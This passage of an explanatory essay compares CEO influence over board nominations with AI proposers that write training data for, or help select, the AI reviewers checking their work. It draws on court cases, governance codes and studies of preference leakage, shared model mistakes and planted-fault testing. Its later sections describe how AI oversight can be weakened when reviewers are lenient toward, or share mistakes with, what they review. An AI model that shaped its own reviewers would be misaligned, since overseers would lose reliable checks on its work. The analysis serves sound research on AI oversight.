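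The amendment has held up in court so far. In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld its "safe harbors" in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, as Bookout, Micheletti and Larkin describe in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*. These provisions protect a transaction from most lawsuits if disinterested directors or shareholders have approved it. The justices did not have to consider the sentence on nominations.

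In June 2026 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, applied the presumption for the first time. *Ayers v. Foley* concerned a $50 million share award to William Foley, the founder and chairman of the insurer Fidelity National Financial. According to Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened*, the shareholder pointed out that directors sat on the boards of other Foley companies, had collected a decade of fees, and had invested alongside him in sports teams. The judge held that this was not enough. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption*, by Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer, adds that she also applied the presumption outside the safe harbors, when considering whether a board can fairly decide if the company should sue.

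The sentence on nominations came up two months later in *Dodiya v. Franklin*, which Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* describes. The father of Whole Earth Brands' CEO had bought the company through an investment vehicle he controlled. A shareholder alleged that the father had appointed one of the company's directors to another board in 2013, had been in a failed venture with that director, and had recommended the director to Whole Earth. The court found the last claim speculative and the ties too weak even when taken together. It also noted that nomination by an interested person is not alone evidence against a director.

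The court still refused to apply the safe harbors to the sale at that early stage, because of allegations that the CEO had leaked confidential information to his father's firm and that the board had later let him see papers about the sale. A Delaware court will therefore examine directors' conduct, but showing who put them on the board does little to help a shareholder's case.

### Tesla's directors in court

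A judge who examines directors one at a time may find that formally independent directors have close ties to the CEO. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, McCormick (2024) ruled on the pay plan, worth up to $55.8 billion, that Tesla's board approved for Elon Musk in 2018. She found that the proxy statement had wrongly described key directors as independent. Musk and his brother did not vote on the plan, and another director was largely absent, leaving six directors. The table gives the main ties she described.

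| Director | Joined | Ties to Musk | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonio Gracias | 2007 | Over $1 billion invested in Musk's companies; regular family holidays together | Not independent |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | 2007 | At least $75 million in Musk's companies besides Tesla; friend of Musk's brother | Beholden in handling this award |
| Brad Buss | 2009 | About 44% of his wealth came from Musk's companies | Beholden in handling this award |
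| Robyn Denholm | 2014 | Director's pay that she called "life-changing" | Beholden in handling this award |
| James Murdoch | 2017 | Long friendship and family holidays together | Not independent |
| Linda Johnson Rice | 2017 | None | No compromising ties |

Musk became Tesla's CEO in October 2008. Gracias and Ehrenpreis, who had the largest investments in his companies, joined the board before that, so they don't count as co-opted. Johnson Rice, the only one without a compromising tie, joined later and does count as co-opted. The joining date would therefore have been a poor guide to which directors on this board might challenge the CEO.

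The later directors also came to the board in different ways. Musk asked his brother about adding Murdoch while they were all on holiday, and then he and Gracias invited him. McCormick relied on Murdoch's friendship with Musk rather than on the invitation. Buss recruited Denholm, whom he knew professionally, and Gracias recommended Johnson Rice, a friend from Chicago.

She also looked at how the directors behaved. Ehrenpreis, who chaired the compensation committee, testified about the talks with Musk: "We were not on different sides of things." This kind of inquiry can identify a compliant director when the listing rules and the joining date do not. It is also slow and expensive. The trial took five days and produced 1,704 exhibits, and the ruling came six years after the board approved the plan.

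In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed McCormick's decision to cancel the award. The justices wrote that they had "varying views on the liability determination" but agreed that cancellation was the wrong remedy (O'Connell 2025). The shareholder received $1 in nominal damages (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*). According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Ruling Mollifies Controllers, Shields Chancery* (2026), the decision left her conclusions about Musk's control intact. But the justices did not endorse them, so her findings on the directors' ties have only the authority of a trial court.

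A similar case would be harder to win now. Under the 2025 amendment, a shareholder with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose a majority of the board counts as controlling only if they have at least a third of the votes and also managerial power. Musk had 21.9% of the votes. The stronger presumption would also apply to any director the board had certified as independent.

### Letting shareholders choose the candidates

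Sweden's corporate governance code gives the job of finding directors to a nomination committee that answers to the shareholders' meeting rather than to the board. Typically the three to five largest shareholders each name a member, and the chair of the board often joins them. The CEO and other executives cannot be members, directors cannot form a majority, and at least one member must be independent of the largest shareholder. The committee proposes the directors, the chair and their fees, and the shareholders vote on its proposals.

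Companies can depart from the code if they explain why, but nearly all listed Swedish companies have such a committee. Its effect is hard to measure because there are few similar companies without one. Comparing Sweden with other countries doesn't help much, since many large Swedish companies have a dominant owner who would watch the CEO closely under any rules.

Sweden's nomination committees, made up of shareholders' representatives, keep the CEO out of the choice of directors, but they depend on shareholders who want to make that choice. They might work less well in the United States, where the largest shareholders of most big companies are the same few fund managers. A fund manager with a representative on 500 committees that each met five times a year would have to staff 2,500 meetings a year. The fund managers might hire specialists for this, or approve whatever names the board suggested.

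A 2005 Italian law requires every listed company to give at least one board seat to a candidate backed by minority shareholders. Shareholders vote for lists of candidates, and the seat goes to the most popular list that has no links to the winning one. Filing a list requires a minimum stake, from 0.5% at the largest companies to 4.5% at some small ones. Investment funds often file a list together, and around half of listed companies have a director elected under this rule.

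One director out of ten cannot dismiss a CEO, but can ask questions, see the board's papers and put objections in the minutes. A shareholder's list can also win most of the seats. At Telecom Italia in 2018, the activist fund Elliott defeated the largest shareholder, Vivendi, and won ten of the fifteen. It is hard to tell whether minority directors improve results, because funds tend to file lists at large companies, which differ from the rest in other ways. In 2024 Italy tightened the rules for boards that propose their own list of successors, giving minority lists more seats in those cases.

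In Britain, the company nominates directors, but if one shareholder holds 30% or more, each independent director must win both a vote of all shareholders and a separate vote that excludes the controlling shareholder. If a candidate fails, the company can hold another vote after 90 days, with the controlling shareholder's votes counted alongside the others.

Such defeats are rare. Most independent shareholders at the retailer Sports Direct voted against its chairman, Keith Hellawell, in September 2016 and again in January 2017. The votes embarrassed the company, but he kept his seat because Mike Ashley, who owned about 55% of the shares and was by then also chief executive, supported him.

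Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that public investors need more power over who serves as an independent director. They point out that a controlling shareholder decides whether an independent director gets and keeps a seat, so the director has reasons to please that shareholder and few to protect anyone else. They propose "enhanced-independence" directors, whom public investors could elect, or at least block and remove. These directors would review decisions in which the controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest, such as a deal with another company the shareholder owns.

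Their argument is about controlling shareholders, but much of it also applies to a CEO who influences the list of candidates. A veto would add little at a widely owned company, though, because ordinary shareholders there already hold a majority of the votes but have no other candidates to vote for.

### Rival candidates in American elections

Proxy access lets shareholders nominate directors without paying for a separate campaign. A group that has held 3% of the shares for three years can usually place its own candidates in the company's proxy statement, for up to a fifth of the seats. The Securities and Exchange Commission tried to impose a version of this on all companies in 2010, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down the next year. Most S&P 500 companies have since adopted proxy access voluntarily, under pressure from investors.

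Hardly anyone has used proxy access. The fund manager GAMCO tried to at National Fuel Gas in 2016, but withdrew after the company objected that GAMCO was seeking influence over control, which proxy access does not allow. Activists are the investors most likely to want a new director, but they often build their stakes quickly and prefer a full campaign. Large index funds meet the ownership test almost everywhere, but do not nominate directors.

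Share prices give conflicting evidence on whether proxy access is valuable. In *Does Shareholder Proxy Access Improve Firm Value?*, Becker, Bergstresser and Subramanian (2013) found that companies whose shareholders were most likely to use the Commission's rule lost value on the day in October 2010 when it unexpectedly delayed the rule. But in *Shareholders in the Boardroom*, Akyol, Lim and Verwijmeren (2012) found that shares tended to fall after earlier announcements that made the rule more likely. The October delay is the better test because it surprised investors more than most steps in making a regulation do, but it is only one event.

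Since September 2022, each side in a contested election has also had to list every candidate on its voting card, known as a universal ballot. This lets a shareholder support, for example, seven of the company's candidates and one of the challenger's. Previously, each side sent out a card with its own candidates, and shareholders voting by post or online generally had to use one card or the other. A challenger must still approach holders of at least 67% of the votes, which costs money, and only a few dozen contests a year reach a vote.

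Shareholder elections can influence directors even though few ever lose. Fos, Li and Tsoutsoura (2018), in *Do Director Elections Matter?*, studied about 30,000 nominations at US companies from 2001 to 2010. Many directors serve three-year terms, so some boards are closer to their next election than others. The closer directors were to election, the more strongly CEO dismissal responded to poor performance. Directors may care about their share of the vote, or about losing seats elsewhere. The result suggests that frequent elections do some good even without a rival candidate, and that directors who want to be re-elected think about shareholders as well as the CEO.

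### Limits on how long directors serve

Britain's corporate governance code lists more than nine years on a board among the circumstances likely to impair a director's independence, but a company can explain why it still considers the director independent. Singapore and Hong Kong have adopted firm nine-year limits for independent directors, although Hong Kong is phasing its limit in.

Tenure limits are based on the idea that directors grow too close to management over time, but they also remove the directors who were there before the CEO. If a company has a strict nine-year limit for outside directors and their starting dates are spread evenly, about one-ninth of them leave each year, and their replacements all join under the sitting CEO. The last column uses the rough line fitted earlier to Coles and colleagues' data, which covers the whole board.

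| CEO's completed years in office | Co-option among outside directors, nine-year limit | Typical Co-option in the US sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Under a nine-year limit on outside directors' service, every outside director who joined before the CEO has had to leave by the CEO's tenth year, including those who hired the CEO. Co-option among the outside directors is therefore 1, however carefully the company chose them. If the board consists of nine independent directors and the CEO, its measured independence is 90%, but its Non-Co-opted Independence is zero.

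The evidence on long-serving directors is mixed. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) found that company value rises with the board's average tenure up to a point and then falls, and that acquisitions, financial reporting and CEO pay follow a similar pattern. Huang and Hilary think directors learn on the job at first and later become too settled. *Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?* (Dou, Sahgal and Zhang, 2015) found that companies with more independent directors who had served at least fifteen years paid the CEO less, were more likely to dismiss a CEO after poor performance, and were less likely to misreport their accounts intentionally.

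Co-option may explain part of the second result. The average CEO in Coles and colleagues' sample had served 8.1 years, so most directors with fifteen years' service would have joined before the CEO. They may be strict because they don't owe the CEO their seats, rather than because of their experience. Companies may also keep only their best directors for that long. Either way, a strict tenure limit would remove some of the directors who seem to monitor best.

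A company that wants regular turnover could let two or three directors who predate the CEO stay beyond the limit. On a board with nine outside directors, keeping two such directors would limit Co-option among the outsiders to 7/9, or 0.78, in the tenth year. The British guideline permits this, but the company has to defend its choice to investors who may judge directors only by years served.

### What is lost if the CEO has no say

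The CEO usually knows best what expertise the company lacks. If the company is about to build its first factory in India, the CEO may know three people who have done it, and know that one of them is impossible to work with. A committee of fund managers would probably have to rely on a search firm, which has an incentive to fill the seat quickly. But the people a CEO knows and likes are also the least likely to challenge the CEO.

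Directors also need the CEO's cooperation. A CEO who expects tough monitoring from directors chosen by others might share less information with them, as in Adams and Ferreira's model. The board would then give worse advice and find it harder to judge performance. Personal hostility can also waste a lot of the board's time, and a good candidate may turn down a seat after learning that the CEO doesn't want them.

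These rules could also make CEOs more expensive to recruit, as Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts. Companies that want a particularly able person may have to offer some influence over the board as well as higher pay. This cost would be smaller if a rule applied to every company, because the candidate could not get a friendlier board by going to a rival.

None of these arguments requires the CEO to control the list of candidates. A nominating committee can ask the CEO which skills the board needs, choose its finalists without further help, and then ask whether the CEO has a serious objection to any of them. This gives the committee the CEO's information without letting the CEO decide who gets considered. It is hard to enforce, because a committee that wants to please the CEO can ask for names in private. Guo and Masulis's result suggests that formal exclusion from the committee still makes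 a difference. They measured its effect on dismissals, though, and a full account would also need to measure the quality of the advice that CEOs get from directors they did not help choose.

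## What does this imply for AI systems that choose or train their own reviewers?

A CEO gains influence over the board by having a say in who joins it. An AI system can gain similar influence over whatever checks its work, because developers increasingly use AI both as proposers, which produce plans, code or other work for approval, and as reviewers, which judge that work before anyone accepts it. A proposer that writes its reviewer's training material helps shape the system that supervises it.

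The studies of boards are about people, and software may not behave the same way. The evidence on AI reviewers comes from experiments with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more text.

### How a proposer can reach its reviewers

AI researcher Eric Drexler argues that important tasks should go to "open agencies" instead of "opaque, unitary agents". In an open agency, some AI systems draft plans, others assess them, and people guide the process, much as managers propose and a board approves in a company. Drexler expects this arrangement to tolerate faults better than a single system would, but it can do so only if the reviewers notice the proposers' mistakes.

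A reader commenting on Drexler's essay *the open agency model* objects that a system can drift toward outcomes nobody wants even if every part is well behaved, citing "misaligned corporations made of good people" as an example. Co-option is one way this could happen, since an honest, competent reviewer could still miss the proposer's mistakes by making the same ones.

Suppose a company uses one model to write software and wants another to check it for security holes. An engineer asks the first model to write and label 20,000 examples of safe and unsafe code for training the checker, and to write the program that passes every change to it. The engineer builds the checker by further training the same general-purpose base model that the first model was built from, because the company already has it. The first model then compares three versions of the checker and recommends one. Each step saves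 time, but together they let the first model shape and help choose its own reviewer, though nobody decided that it should.

These steps would affect the reviewer in different ways. The reviewer learns what counts as a fault from the examples and labels. The program controls which files the reviewer sees, much as a chair controls the board's agenda, so if it skips some files, even a good reviewer will miss the faults in them. A shared base model is more like a family tie, such as the one between Elon Musk and his brother on Tesla's board, which exists regardless of who joined first. Of these steps, recommending one of the versions is most like a CEO suggesting a director. The experiments cover training data, labels and shared origins, but for the program and the recommendation, the comparison with boards is an inference.

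### How much of the work AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and none was at AL5.

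Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's own models then rated how much of the work its models had done. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company also thinks other laboratories could reproduce the index with outside validation.

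Ordinary AI research includes writing training data, evaluation code and comparisons between models, so a system that leads a quarter of that research will have many chances to influence its reviewers. The 26% figure is not evidence that Claude picks or trains its reviewers.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of steps, were working on its main internal platform at any time in August. An online monitor checks every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two records per 1,000, so roughly one record in every one or two million reaches a person.

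Human reviewers are also becoming the bottleneck in routine checking. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint. A company in that position has an obvious reason to hand more of the reviewing to AI. OpenAI may soon face the same choice, since it says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers measure how automation affects oversight, as well as the extent of automation, because oversight may not improve as quickly as models do.

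### Judges and the models they taught

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers because people are slow and expensive. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a judge gives higher marks to a model trained on the judge's own writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three larger models then judged the trained copies against each other, two at a time, on 1,305 questions.

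Their measure compares how often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge with how often it wins when its rival's teacher is:

Score for one student = (win rate under own teacher − average of the two win rates) ÷ average of the two win rates

The preference leakage score is the average for the two students. If the students are equally good, and each wins 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, the score is (62 − 50) ÷ 50, or 24%. If the teachers agree on the win rates, the score is zero.

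The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student model, Qwen 2.5 14B (27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%).

These figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the bias is widespread. Every pair with a high score includes Gemini, and one biased judge is enough to produce a high score. If GPT-4o gave two equally good students 50% each and Gemini gave its own student 70%, the score would be about 21%. The score also misses any preference both judges share, so the zero for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither is biased or that both are biased in the same way.

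The next tests used only Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. They varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model that had learned from the judge, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model that had learned from the judge, using different prompts | 22.3% |
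| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same developer but a different series | 2.8% |

The judge's preferences passed through another model to the student almost intact. The score also rose with the proportion of the training data that came from the judge, with no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared. When the student learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of from whole answers, the score was only 5.2%. A proposer that only labels examples may therefore pass on its preferences less strongly than one that writes the examples.

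In all of these experiments the reviewer had taught the proposer, while co-option corresponds to the proposer teaching the reviewer. Li and colleagues include that case in their definition of related models but did not test it. A similar bias seems likely, since the two models would share habits whichever one did the teaching.

Training data can also pass on traits that a person would not find by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model that favoured owls write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to favour owls too. This generally happened only when both models started from the same base model, as would usually be the case if a company built its proposer and reviewer together.

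### Similar models make similar mistakes

Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models can recognise their own text and tend to prefer it. Excluding the judge from the models it ranks is supposed to avoid this problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether judges also favour other models that resemble them.

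They measured resemblance by how often two models give the same answer, after allowing for chance:

Similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each get half of a set of ten-option questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 25% of the questions and will choose the same wrong option on about 3%, so they will agree on about 28% by chance. If they actually agree on 64%, they are 36 points above chance out of a possible 72, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

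Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models to difficult questions in 14 subjects as right or wrong, without an answer key. Goel and colleagues measured the models' true accuracy using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

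The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because a good model will tend to agree with a good judge. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and remained significant for all nine judges.

"Bias" may be a slightly misleading word for this. Without an answer key, a judge presumably accepts an answer that matches the one it would have given, so a mistake that both models make passes as correct. This would happen even if the judge had no preference for related models, because it lacks the knowledge to catch the mistake.

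Goel and colleagues also compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. A company that buys its reviewer from a competitor may therefore get less independence than it expects. The models they studied are far weaker than the best of 2026, though, and the trend may not have continued.

Shared mistakes matter a great deal when a company relies on more than one reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% do. Testing each reviewer alone would not reveal the difference, because each still catches 90%.

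### Which of the directors' reasons carry over

Of the reasons an appointee might go easy on the CEO, like-mindedness applies best to AI reviewers. Goel and colleagues compare their AI judges with human recruiters, who tend to prefer applicants with skills like their own. Extending the comparison to boards is a small inference. Like a director who sincerely agrees with the CEO, a reviewer similar to the model it reviews accepts a wrong answer because it looks right. Two models can end up alike because they learned from the same text, whereas a CEO has to seek out like-minded directors.

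Telling a like-minded reviewer to be strict is unlikely to help much. Li and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4, using answers that people had already compared. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose an answer from one of its student models than wrongly rejected one. The gap was 17.8 percentage points before they changed the instructions and 18.3 after. Having GPT-4 reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6.

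No one has demonstrated a counterpart to a director's gratitude in AI judges. A grateful director knows who arranged the appointment, but when Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small program trained for the task sorted the three students' answers correctly 82.4% of the time, so the students did have distinctive styles. The judges apparently responded to those styles without connecting them to a particular model.

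The wish to be renominated matters only if the developer keeps or retrains reviewers according to whether the proposer approves of them. Suppose five of a developer's ten reviewers reject 30% of the proposer's work and the other five reject 10%. Every month the developer drops the two reviewers that the proposer rates least helpful, which are always strict ones, and adds one new reviewer of each kind. After three months only two strict reviewers remain, and the average rejection rate has fallen from 20% to 14%.

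No reviewer in this example has to fear losing its place. A director who is worried about renomination changes how he or she votes, but here each reviewer stays the same and the developer changes which ones it keeps. Retraining a reviewer on the proposer's approval would have the same effect within a single model. This argument is based on how selection works, and none of the experiments above tested it. The developer can easily prevent the effect by basing decisions about keeping or retraining reviewers on later evidence about whether they were right.

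Directors may also be slow to condemn a decision they once supported. An AI reviewer that can see its own earlier approvals might behave similarly, but the developer can run a fresh copy that has no access to them, which a board cannot do with a director.

In the Hermalin–Weisbach model, a board has less reason to check a CEO with a good record. Developers may likewise check a proposer less as it improves, and Goel and colleagues expect people to defer more to AI oversight as mistakes become harder to find. However, a CEO's record comes partly from profits and share prices, which the board does not control. If a proposer's record consists mainly of its reviewers' verdicts, a reviewer that shares its mistakes will make the proposer look better than it is, giving the developer less reason to check.

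### Reviewers that came before the proposer

The closest equivalent of a director who predates the CEO is a reviewer whose training ended before the proposer existed, because the proposer cannot have written any of the reviewer's training data. The lowest score in the table above also came from older judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, which showed little preference for students of the newer GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

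But an older reviewer may be less capable. Unlike a director, who stays just as competent when a new CEO arrives, a language model can fall well behind its successor within a year. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the smaller judges' scores depended less on the answers' accuracy and more on how similar the model being judged was to the judge. A developer that chooses a weak reviewer for its independence could therefore get a worse judge that still favors models like itself.

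A weaker model can know things that a stronger one doesn't. Goel and colleagues took small models already trained for particular tasks and used their answers to train larger ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the small models that taught them. The gain was greater where the two models made different mistakes. The experiment tested teaching rather than reviewing, but it suggests keeping an older reviewer alongside a new one if their mistakes differ.

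Another option is to use outside reviewers, as Sweden does when it lets shareholders' representatives nominate directors. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's reviewers are people, but the same question of who chooses them applies. METR takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access to their models. After about 11 weeks, it estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and that most of the acceleration was due to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

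KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. METR published this unwelcome finding despite being invited by the company. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave everyone else unable to check METR's conclusions.

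### Testing reviewers with planted faults

A developer can test a reviewer by planting known faults in a proposer's work and counting how many the reviewer finds, whereas a company cannot stage an accounting fraud to see whether its audit committee notices. If the developer plants 200 faults and the reviewer catches 150, the detection rate is 75%, give or take about six percentage points. The test also needs some faultless work, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every fault.

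Researchers can measure oversight more directly in AI reviewers than they ever could in boards. Coles and colleagues had to infer how closely directors watched a CEO from rare events such as dismissals. A developer can train two copies of a reviewer, one on the proposer's data and one on data from people, and give both work containing the same faults. If the first copy catches fewer, the training data is the likely cause.

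The result is only as good as the choice of faults. If the proposer writes them, they will be faults it can already recognise, and a reviewer trained on its data will probably recognise them too. The important faults are those the proposer would make without noticing. People or an unrelated system should therefore write the faults, and the developer should add real ones found after the reviewer has approved the work.

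Known answers can also help correct a reviewer's bias. Li and colleagues' most effective remedy used a separate set of examples to adjust the judge's scores afterwards, and it cut GPT-4's gap from 17.8 points to 7.3. Disguising who wrote the work gave mixed results. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the preference leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%, but paraphrasing them did not reduce GPT-4's gap.

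Reviewers are probably most reliable where the work has a definite answer. Li and colleagues found the least bias on mathematical questions and more on writing and programming, where several answers may be acceptable. Planted faults are hardest to design for that kind of work, because people may disagree about what counts as a fault.
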